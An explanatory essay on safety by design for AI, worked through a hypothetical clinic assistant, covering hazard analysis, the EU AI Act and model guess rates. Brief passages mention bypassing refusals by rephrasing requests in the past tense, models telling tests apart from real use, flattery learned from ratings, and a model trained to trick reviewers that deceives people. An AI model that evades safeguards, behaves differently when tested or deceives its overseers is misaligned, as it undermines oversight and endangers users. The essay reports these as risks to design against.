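# Safety by design for AI systems, and the case for a shared repository of tools and good practices

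## What safety by design means

Safety by design means removing or reducing the harm a product could do while planning and building it, instead of adding protections once people are already using it. Engineers of bridges, aircraft and chemical plants worked this way long before anyone applied the phrase to artificial intelligence. For an AI system, the design choices include which data to train it on, what it may do without a person's approval, and how it handles questions it cannot answer well.

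A hypothetical clinic network has an assistant on its website that can answer patients' questions about their medicines, book appointments and request repeat prescriptions. It handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 100 of them contain a question where a wrong answer could injure someone.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), an evidence review with contributions from 96 experts, includes safety by design in a table of risk management practices. The table describes it as a practice that "centres user safety in the design and development" of whatever a company offers, and lists aviation and energy as fields where the practice is common. The report's two examples for general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) are keeping harmful and illegal content out of the training data as far as possible and testing for a wide range of risks before release.

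That description mentions only users, but an AI system can also harm people who don't use it, such as a child whose mother asks a clinic's AI assistant what dose to give. And only the first of the two examples is strictly a design choice, because after testing finds a problem, someone still has to change the design.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), dropped its entry for safety by design. Neither its table of mitigation practices nor its glossary defines the term, though a figure caption mentions "safe-by-design algorithms" as spanning several stages of development. The report still includes the practice: it treats making the model itself safer, for example by filtering its training data, as the first line of defence, and monitoring in use as the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026),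 which appeared in July, orders the research on trustworthy systems much as an engineer would: specify what the system is for, design and build it, then verify that it works as specified.

### Four uses of the phrase

The phrase "safety by design" is vague partly because it comes from more than one field. The oldest is safety engineering, which is concerned with accidents and anyone they might harm, including passengers, workers and people living near a plant.

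The phrase took on a second meaning in online safety. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator for online harms, began its Safety by Design initiative in 2018 to get technology companies to plan for abuse before they launch a service. In this field, the concern is mostly harm that people do to each other through a product, such as bullying or the grooming of children, and a typical measure is to make children's accounts private by default. eSafety also puts user safety at the centre of design and development, so the 2025 entry seems to combine the regulator's wording with the industries where engineers use the phrase.

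Cybersecurity specialists use the term "secure by design" for building in protection against attackers. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies abroad urged software makers to take on more of the burden of security, for instance by no longer shipping every copy of a product with the same default password. Someone who tricks the clinic's assistant into revealing patients' records exploits a security failure, but a safety failure can happen without an attacker, as when an honest patient gets a wrong dose. A system can do well on security and badly on safety, or the reverse.

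The term has its most ambitious meaning in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. There, a "safe-by-design" AI is a system whose construction gives strong grounds, ideally a mathematical proof, for believing that it will not act against people. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that such proofs did not yet scale to large models and that they assume the conditions of use match the conditions of testing. Developers can apply the engineering sense of the term now because it requires less than proof.

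### Four strategies from safety engineering

The engineering sense also comes with a method. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) picks out four practices that many branches of engineering share, because Hansson knew of no fully general account of the principles of safe design. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the literature and sorts them into the categories that AI researchers have since borrowed: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies these categories to systems that learn from data.

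All of this work relies on decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because the odds are known even though the outcome is not. A designer mostly faces uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds and perhaps not even the full range of outcomes. Varshney defines safety as the reduction of both, for events severe enough to count as harm. Ordinary machine learning deals only with risk, because it looks for the model with the lowest average error on its training examples, and a low average can hide serious failures. If the clinic's assistant handled its 99,900 harmless conversations perfectly and got all 100 dangerous ones wrong, it would still be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

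**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm, instead of guarding against it. For example, an airship without hydrogen needs no protection against hydrogen fires. Varshney's AI example is a model simple enough for people to read, from which the developer has removed every factor that does not cause the outcome. Suppose a model for predicting illness has learned to rely on the layout of one hospital's forms. If the model is readable, a person can spot this reliance and remove it before the model is used at another hospital, where it would fail. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) excludes opaque models that are explained afterwards, because the explanation is not the rule the model actually uses.

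By that standard, today's large language models, which learn from text and produce it, do not qualify either. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes inherently safe AI as far off and concentrates on the other strategies. This seems too pessimistic if we also consider the equipment around the model. If the clinic's assistant can only repeat an existing prescription and has no means of changing the dose, no conversation can make it do so, however opaque the model is.

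**Safety reserves** are spare strength. An engineer who applies a safety factor of 2 to a bridge designs it to bear twice the greatest load it should ever meet. In Varshney's version the load is the unknown gap between the data a model learned from and the people it will serve. Let $\theta$ stand for that unknown, $R(h,\theta)$ for the expected loss from model $h$ if $\theta$ turns out to be the truth, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest loss any model could have achieved had the developer known $\theta$ in advance. The developer then picks the model that keeps the worst case of the ratio,

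$$\max_{\theta} \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)},$$

as small as possible. (A safety margin does the same with the difference between the two.)

Suppose nine in ten of the clinic's training examples come from younger patients and one in ten from older ones. Model A errs on 1 per cent of younger patients' questions and 12 per cent of older patients'; model B errs on 2 and 4 per cent. A has the slightly lower average error rate on the training examples, 2.1 per cent against 2.2. But if the best achievable rates are 1 per cent for younger patients and 3 per cent for older ones, A's error rate is up to four times the best achievable, while B's is at most twice. A developer who does not know which patients will turn up should therefore choose B, although it makes twice as many errors as A on younger patients' questions.

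**Safe fail** means that the system stays safe when it stops working as intended, as a train does when the driver falls asleep and lets go of the dead man's handle. The AI counterpart is the reject option, where the model gives no answer and passes the case to a person. A model that sorts cases into classes is usually least confident near the line between two classes, so low confidence is a reasonable basis for rejecting a case where the model had many training examples. Where it had few or none, the position of the line is close to a guess, and confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Varshney therefore recommends always sending rare combinations of features to a person, however confident the model is. In the clinic, a patient on an unusual mix of drugs would go straight to a pharmacist.

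**Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the core of the machine, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney's AI examples include software that warns inexperienced staff when they are about to set up a model badly, and publishing code and data so that outsiders can look for hazards. At the clinic, a pharmacist might read a sample of conversations each week. These measures depend on people continuing to carry them out, so they are a poor substitute for removing a hazard when that is possible.

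### How a developer builds a model and turns it into a system

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice and are sometimes handled by different companies. In the first stage, the developer collects and cleans data, which for a leading language model means an immense number of examples from across the internet. Deciding what data to leave out is the developer's first substantive safety choice.

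Pretraining comes next. The model is a network of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the numbers to make the right word a little more likely. This process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, but it has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way, and it contains no hand-written rules that an inspector could look up.

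The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller, more selective dataset. One method is to train it on examples of good answers. Another is to have people rate its answers and reward the model for producing the kind they prefer. At this stage, the developer decides which requests the model should refuse and how readily it should admit doubt. These choices can also do harm. For example, people tend to like agreement, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter them.

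System integration turns the model into a system by adding instructions, input and output filters, an interface, and connections to other software. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. At this stage, the clinic's assistant gets access to the appointment book and the prescription form. Developers call it an agent because it can now act. The safety choices now concern what the assistant can access and which actions need a person's consent.

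Deployment, the fifth stage, determines who may use the system and on what terms. A developer may also publish the model's weights, making it an "open-weight" model that anyone can download, run and alter. Monitoring and updating then continue for as long as the system is in use. A clinic network will rarely carry out all these stages itself. It is more likely to deploy a model that another company trained, when the choices about data and pretraining have already been made.

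### The argument for acting early, and its limit

The clinic's position illustrates half the case for acting early, which is that each choice limits the ones after it. Once a model has absorbed dangerous knowledge in pretraining, the developer can try to suppress it, but Bengio and colleagues describe current "unlearning" methods as fragile and prone to unintended effects on other abilities. Training a model to refuse is also fragile, and researchers have bypassed refusals simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Starting again with the dangerous material removed would solve the problem in principle, but it would require another pretraining run.

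Users are in an even worse position because, as Hansson points out, a designer can often solve safety problems that are virtually impossible for later users to solve. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes the case of a driver who died in Florida in 2016 when a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. Tesla stressed that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged human error but also found fault with the design, which let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla had relied on a warning to prevent a problem that the car's design should have prevented.

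The second reason to remove hazards at the design stage is that guards against them sometimes fail. Suppose the clinic's assistant would answer 10 of its 100 dangerous questions wrongly each month, and a filter stops nine of those answers. One still gets through every month, or twelve a year, and that figure holds only while patients phrase their questions much as they did when the network tested the filter. By contrast, the assistant can't alter a dose wrongly, because it was built with no means of altering one. But removing hazards also makes the assistant less useful. The network could eliminate every wrong answer about medicines by forbidding the subject, but the assistant could then do little more than book appointments.

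Both halves assume that the designer knows what the hazards are, as an airship builder knows that hydrogen burns. Developers of general-purpose models discover some of what their models can do only after training them, and Bengio and colleagues say that some abilities are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. In 2025, several companies tested finished models, could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Sometimes the hazard comes from a design choice, such as a warm tone, which a clinic might want in an assistant. Their review also describes an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as before on standard benchmark tests.

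The objection is correct that no list of hazards written before training will be complete. This rules out treating design as a phase that ends, but developers can repeat it. Bengio and colleagues present risk management as a cycle, and Dobbe wants hazard analysis, the systematic search for dangerous states, to continue through operation. Suppose the clinic discovers that its warm assistant agrees with patients who propose doubling a missed dose. Repeating the design means returning to the fine-tuning that made the assistant warm, and asking what else it changed, before settling for a filter on the word "double".

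Safety problems can be fixed after they are discovered only if the developer can still replace the model. A developer can do this when the model runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. Problems also have to be found before they cause harm, and testing has become less reliable for this because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

Older engineering offers a way to guard against the remaining hazards, those nobody has found yet. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and a calculation that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they saved. A good engineer would still fit the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. The clinic's equivalent is a pharmacist whom patients can reach without going through the assistant. The network can arrange this before it knows what the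 model will get wrong.

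## Finding the hazards and setting safety requirements

Developers can design out only the hazards that someone has identified. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a systematic method for identifying them. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) mentions its use in NASA's space programme, nuclear power and aviation.

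STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen without anything breaking. Suppose a mother asks the clinic's assistant how much of a painkiller to give, without mentioning that it is for her child, and the assistant states the correct adult dose. Every component has worked as specified, but the child is still in danger. The booking tool could crash every day without hurting anyone, as long as patients can phone instead. The first of Leveson's lessons for AI that Dobbe lists is that safety and reliability are different properties, and a system can have one without the other.

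### Working through the clinic's assistant

The analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that a stakeholder in the system would find unacceptable. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) identifies them by listing the stakeholders and what each of them values. At the clinic, a patient could be injured or go without a medicine they need, and a stranger could learn about a patient's illness. A pharmacist could spend every afternoon correcting the assistant's requests.

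From the losses the team works back to hazards, which for Leveson are states that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are at their worst. The clinic's main hazards are:

- A patient has wrong advice about a medicine.
- A patient who needs urgent help is waiting for an ordinary appointment.
- The prescription queue contains a request for a medicine that the patient should no longer take.
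- A conversation displays another patient's details.

Wrong advice is a hazard, but it may not lead to injury, because the patient may check the leaflet in the packet. The analysis concentrates on hazards because the network can do a good deal about the advice but cannot make patients read leaflets. An entry such as "the model makes things up" would be premature, because it is only one cause of wrong advice, and a team that began with it would probably look no further than the model.

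The team next draws a diagram of who controls what, with an arrow from each controller to the thing it controls, and checks whether a second arrow carries feedback the other way. The assistant controls what the patient reads, and it sends requests to the appointment book and the prescription queue. A doctor approves or rejects each prescription request. The network's software team writes the assistant's instructions and decides when to install a new version of the model, which another company trains. According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what it controls, and a model of how that thing behaves. The assistant can observe rather little. It can look up a patient's prescriptions, but it learns about medicines bought at the supermarket only if the patient mentions them, and it never learns what the patient did with its advice.

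The team then takes the control actions one at a time and works out how each could create a hazard. The checklist Hong and colleagues use for this covers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or cut short. The table applies a condensed version to three of the clinic's control actions.

| Control action | Absent | Incorrect | Mistimed or out of order | Too long or too short |
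|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers a question about a dose | A patient who has taken too much gets no instruction to seek help | It states an adult dose for a child | It states a dose before asking who will take the medicine | It gives the single dose but leaves out the daily maximum |
| Assistant requests a repeat prescription | The patient runs out | It requests a medicine that the doctor has stopped | The request arrives before the doctor has seen a new blood test | It keeps requesting a medicine meant for a short course |
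| Software team updates the model | A known fault remains | The new version is worse on medicines | The team installs it before testing it | The team stops watching for problems after one day |

A test of the model's medical knowledge would miss many of these hazards, because a model can get every dose right on the test and still state one too early when talking to a user.

For each unsafe action, the team looks for possible causes. The assistant might give an adult dose for a child because the mother did not mention a child, because it was instructed to be brief, or because the filter recognises a drug's generic name but not its brand name. People are part of the system, so the team also looks for causes of their mistakes. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to clinicians who use diagnostic software. The possible causes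 it lists include misleading explanations and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. For example, a clinic doctor who has approved 60 correct requests in a row may hardly read the next one.

Finally, the team writes requirements, and the simplest way is to invert the hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to highly capable AI, takes the hazard that a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards and inverts it into a requirement that the safeguards match the model's abilities at all times. It also requires the system to detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

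The clinic can write requirements in similar pairs. The assistant must not request a medicine that a doctor has stopped, and if such a request reaches the queue anyway, the doctor's screen must flag it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that the team can trace each requirement back to a hazard and a loss, so the reason for it is on record. If a manager later wants the assistant to stop asking who will take a medicine because the question makes conversations longer, the record will show which injury the question is meant to prevent.

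### A requirement that a test can show to be broken

Some requirements are easy to check. For example, an engineer can look through the assistant's functions and confirm that none of them changes a dose. Requirements about wrong advice are harder to check, because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never give it.

No test result could show that an assistant had violated the requirement "The assistant shall be safe", because it doesn't specify which conversations to examine, what counts as a failure or how many failures are too many. "The assistant shall never give harmful advice" is better because one harmful answer would violate it, but every current model would probably do so eventually.

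The network therefore requires that **under 1 per cent of hazardous conversations result in a harmful answer reaching the patient.** With 100 such conversations a month, that means less than one harmful answer a month on average. A filter that still lets one through every month leaves the rate at exactly 1 per cent, so the system narrowly misses the requirement.

The rate has to cover only the hazardous conversations, because an average over all 100,000 would hide the failures. Because the requirement applies to what "reaches the patient", the network measures the whole system and can meet the requirement with a better model, a better filter or a pharmacist who checks answers before they go out. The team also has to define "harmful" in advance. A reasonable definition is an answer that could injure a patient who relies on it, including a refusal or a vague reply when the patient needs urgent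 help. If refusals didn't count, an assistant that turned everyone away, even someone who had taken an overdose, would pass.

The 1 per cent does not come from STPA, which involves no estimate of how likely anything is. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case analysis. Dobbe, following Leveson, is wary of relying on probabilities because a single figure can cover many different dangerous scenarios. The clinic's figure has this problem, since either 11 upset stomachs or 11 deaths a year would satisfy it. The clinic therefore also needs absolute requirements for the worst cases. Somebody also has to justify the choice of 1 per cent, and a sensible starting point is how often patients now get harmful answers from the phone line or web search that the assistant would replace.

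### Starting from components, or from a list

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts from the parts of a system. The team lists each component or step, the ways it can go wrong, and the effects and causes of each failure. It then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), likelihood of occurrence ($O$) and difficulty of detection ($D$), and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

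$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D.$$

The team deals with the highest numbers first. (Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, but it has to run the other way if a higher product is to mean a higher risk.)

Suppose the clinic's filter misses a drug's brand name. The team might score this 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 216. A double-booked appointment might score 2, 6 and 2, which multiply to 24, so the filter rightly comes first. But multiplying the scores can mislead. A fatal failure that is very rare and fairly easy to detect might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, while a trivial but constant nuisance scores 1 × 10 × 4 = 40.

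FMEA suits parts with definite functions, such as the connection to the appointment book, which can time out or stop working when a supplier changes its data format. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the method to failures in data, models, tools and organisations, and matches them with warning signals and controls. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats a training method as a component. In its example, training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the resulting model deceives people and takes harmful actions.

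The method has more trouble with harm that involves no failed part, such as when a child receives the correct adult dose. It also needs parts that people can tell apart. A research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that in larger models "the boundaries are not there anymore", because a function is spread across the network. STPA avoids this problem by treating the model as one controller among several. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) reports that people often regard STPA as covering all the causes that the classical reliability methods find, and more. To cover that much, the team has to understand the whole clinic before it can draw it.

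A ready-made list of AI risks is much quicker, and it can include problems that other organisations learned about from accidents. But most such lists leave out how the harm comes about, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which tries to fill this gap by working backwards from reports of real incidents. A wrong dose could fairly be called "misinformation", but that label would not lead anyone to make the assistant ask who the medicine is for. The clinic would probably get the most from a list by using it after the STPA to check whether the team has missed a whole category. The team can then use FMEA to analyse the software connections.

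### What happened when people tried these methods

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, though only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then ten minutes discussing it with the practitioner. The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would give useful structure to work that was mostly improvised. Many liked that STPA begins with the people who could be hurt.

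Participants doubted that their companies would adopt either method. One product manager thought adoption would take "an entirely new type of person" and very different incentives. Participants said they would explore STPA only if they saw concrete evidence that it worked. Some also wondered how to analyse a system with no defined application, such as a large language model. This doubt is more serious for the company that trains the clinic's model than for the clinic, which knows what its assistant is for. The interviews recorded first impressions, so they are better evidence about obstacles to adoption than about whether the methods find hazards.

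Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the time and money that hazard analysis takes. They applied a modified STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails, with OpenAI's GPT-4o drafting much of the analysis. They identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and the model's work on the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. With a person supervising, they merged the hazards into 50. One they would not otherwise have anticipated was that the app might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions. They also found that nothing in the design ensured that anyone would look at their own remedy, a monitoring dashboard.

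This shows that a small team can search broadly for hazards, but not how many of the 50 an experienced safety engineer would have found. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of them. When generating a list of hazards takes almost no effort, deciding which ones matter becomes the harder task, and the researchers leave that to the developers.

Medical teams have gone further by analysing real equipment. *Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes how four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists (who plan radiation doses) analysed a machine that was new to their hospital. They mapped each step of treatment, asked doctors and therapists about their safety concerns, and continued the analysis through the machine's first year of use. None of the seven had worked with this kind of treatment before, so the study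 suggests that clinical staff can carry out STPA if their employer gives them the time.

Some researchers are trying to reduce the time and expert input that failure mode and effects analysis requires. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had physicists, quality engineers and software developers use four language models to look for additional ways a radiation-planning tool could fail.

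A language model that helps with safety analysis can itself create hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds several, including a report being issued with unresolved errors and a doctored system description steering the analysis. The paper uses these hazards to set rules that the software enforces.

Even in medicine, research on language models often skips this work. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review, found that only six of the studies it covered (20 per cent) had analysed failures, and one had examined the risks to patients.

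### The order of measures in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make part of this work compulsory for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Article 9 requires the provider, roughly the developer, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep doing so throughout the system's life. Providers must also consider foreseeable misuse.

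The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, sets out the measures in order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add controls for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

This order matches the preference in safety engineering for removing a hazard over guarding against it. If Article 9 covered the clinic's assistant, the provider could not rely on a notice telling patients to check children's doses when it could have made the assistant ask who the medicine was for. Providers must also consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18, and test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, such as the clinic's 1 per cent.

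Article 9 sets no threshold for acceptable risk. It requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider has to make that case. The Commission's original proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser, in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called that test unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. The final wording is easier to comply with but leaves more to the provider's judgement.

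None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules, many of which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the clinic's assistant if the law treats it as a medical device. An assistant that only booked appointments would probably not be high-risk. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit requirements that overlap with a product law giving at least equal protection.

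The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines Article 15 of the Act, which requires an appropriate level of robustness, meaning roughly that a system keeps performing well when conditions change. Article 15 gives designers no metrics or limits of acceptability. An existing standard on neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. As with "the assistant shall be safe", nobody could build a system that meets this requirement, or test whether one does.

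Tamponi and colleagues propose that a provider specify which aspect of performance must stay stable, and under which changes. For the clinic, engineers can design to a requirement that the rate of harmful answers stay under 1 per cent when someone misspells a drug, uses its brand name, writes in a second language or mentions only at the end that the patient is a child.

The Act is vague partly on purpose, because one law has to cover very different systems. A filter that selects videos for children should reject anything doubtful, while a shop may accept some false alarms from software that detects shoplifters. No single metric would suit both, so Tamponi and colleagues don't ask for numbers in the Act itself. They want standards for particular fields under the general ones, and a shared repository of methods and benchmarks that providers can add to. Until such standards exist, each provider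 has to write its own requirement and be ready to justify it.

### How the analysis goes wrong

A team in a hurry may copy another team's list of hazards, but Rismani and colleagues warn that the results of an STPA or FMEA do not always hold in a different context. For example, a list from a clinic that treats only adults would contain nothing about children's doses. A team may also use a language model to generate a long list that nobody has thought about. One way to detect entries that didn't come from the team's own analysis is to pick a few and ask the team to point to the control action in its own drawing that could cause each one.

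A careful team can still leave out the people who would be hurt. A research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that one of the biggest challenges was "Who is it in a room?" A product manager said that the necessary people are rarely on the team, and that finding and briefing them takes time and money.

Dobbe uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to show where such an omission can lead. The authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into heavy debt and had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that an analysis should have included what a wrong classification would do to a family's finances and health, which would have shown the need for legal protection and a way to contest the decision. The clinic's team can do the same by involving parents, carers and patients who struggle with written English while it is still listing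 losses, because their objections will be much harder to act on once the assistant is finished.

Requirements can also end up with no one responsible for them. One product manager interviewed by Rismani and colleagues could not tell whether the research team or the product managers were supposed to check that a test dataset was representative. An ethics analyst said the team assessing a component might have no power to act on what it found.

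The clinic's 1 per cent is vulnerable to this because it depends on the company that trains the model, the software team that runs the filter and the pharmacists who take the difficult questions. Each could reasonably assume another was watching the rate, and a new version of the model could change it overnight. The network should name one person who receives the figure every month and has the authority to switch off answers about medicines when it is too high.

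## Choosing a kind of system that can do less harm

Developers choose what kind of system to build before they make decisions about training or filters. That choice usually removes more hazards than training or filters do, because a system cannot misuse an ability it lacks. For example, developers don't need to monitor the rate of harmful answers from a system that never composes answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as depending on intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. A developer can limit each of these separately.

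### Four systems for the clinic

The clinic network could do without AI and leave patients with the phone line. It could install a retrieval tool that shows patients the relevant passage, word for word, from leaflets its pharmacists have approved. It could use a language model that writes its own answers but has no connection to patients' records or any other software. Or it could build the agent described so far, which also books appointments and requests prescriptions.

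| System | Hazards it removes | Hazards that remain | What patients lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Everything the assistant could get wrong | Mistakes on the phone, or on websites that patients consult instead | Answers at night and without a queue |
| Retrieval of approved text | Invented advice, wrong requests, leaks from records | The right leaflet for the wrong person | Answers that combine several facts about them |
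| Model that only advises | Wrong requests, leaks from records | Wrong advice, including advice to wait when the case is urgent | Answers based on their records; booking in the same conversation |
| Agent that acts | None | All of the above | Nothing |

Doing without AI is less safe than it looks, because patients will still have questions at midnight, and some will ask a public chatbot that the network can't influence and that may be worse than a mediocre assistant.

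Retrieval creates extra work for pharmacists that is easy to miss. Suppose 20,000 of the month's conversations concern medicines, the approved leaflets cover 70 per cent of them, and a pharmacist takes the rest. If the same share holds for the 100 dangerous questions, 70 of them get an approved passage. Even if the tool picks the wrong passage for two of these, the clinic gives two harmful answers a month, compared with ten from the unfiltered assistant. But because the tool cannot identify which of the uncovered questions are dangerous, the pharmacists get all 6,000 of them, about 200 a day, to catch the 30 dangerous ones.

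The network can also use different systems for different tasks. An ordinary web form can book appointments. A second form can offer repeat prescriptions from a list of the patient's current medicines, so that nobody can request one that the record shows as stopped. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest a more rigorous version of this approach, in which developers replace neural networks in key parts of a system with conventional software whose behaviour they can formally verify. With both forms in place, the agent adds only the convenience of doing everything in one conversation. That doesn't seem enough to justify the extra hazards, unless many patients struggle with forms.

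### How often a model guesses

If the network does want a model to write answers about medicines, it still has to choose one, and leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test of factual recall in fields that include health and law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate as

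$$\text{guess rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its high reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium have the lowest rate, 4 per cent. Other leading models guess far more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum setting, guessed on 51 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly in an earlier version of the test.

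Suppose there are ten dangerous questions a month that neither kind of model can answer correctly. A model with a guess rate of 4 per cent would give 0.4 wrong answers a month on average, and one with a rate of 51 per cent would give about five. If every wrong answer were harmful and there were no other errors, the first model would need no filter to meet the clinic's requirement of fewer than one harmful answer a month, while the second would far exceed that limit.

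The guess rate does not measure how often a model is wrong overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12 per cent of its answers must have been wrong. That is 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it failed to answer correctly, a guess rate of roughly 57 per cent. A model that knew only 30 per cent of the answers and guessed at a tenth of the rest would be wrong on just 7 per cent, but it would leave 63 per cent without a full answer. The clinic might still prefer it, if it had enough pharmacists. (The third-lowest guess rate, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.)

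Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. GPT-6 Astra's 51 per cent was down from 92 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy. Developers do not seem to get such results by training on the test. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions, a tenth of the total, and across 86 models the average score on these was within 0.2 points of the average on the private questions.

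The test checks only recall, so it also misses hazards such as stating an adult dose before asking who will take it. It counts a mistake about a contract the same as a mistake about insulin. The network could reasonably use the published rates to draw up a shortlist, but it should then measure the rate on its own patients' questions, giving each system the leaflets and instructions that the finished assistant will have.

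### Guaranteed safe AI

Any measured rate, including the clinic's own, holds only while the questions stay similar to those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues consider such evidence too weak for systems that could do great harm, and they compare relying on it to building bridges before engineers understood the theory. About 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. With better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent a decade.

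Their alternative, "guaranteed safe AI", requires a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world around it. It also requires a **safety specification**, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** then produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification. If $A$ is the AI system, $S$ the specification and $M$ the world model, the verifier has to show that

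$$P_M(A \text{ violates } S) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the highest probability of a violation that people are willing to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle such limits by collective deliberation. The subscript $M$ means that the probability is calculated inside the world model, and may differ from the probability in the world.

Under the clinic's rule, the assistant must not request a medicine that a doctor has stopped. Suppose the assistant sends 2,000 requests a month and two separate programs check each one. In the world model, each program misses at most one stopped medicine in 1,000 and the two fail independently, so both miss the same one at most once in a million. The chance of any violation in a month is then at most 2,000 × 0.000001, or 0.002. If the network has set $\delta$ at 0.01 a month, the system passes.

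But both programs read the same patient record, and if the record is out of date they fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system proved to meet its specification in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

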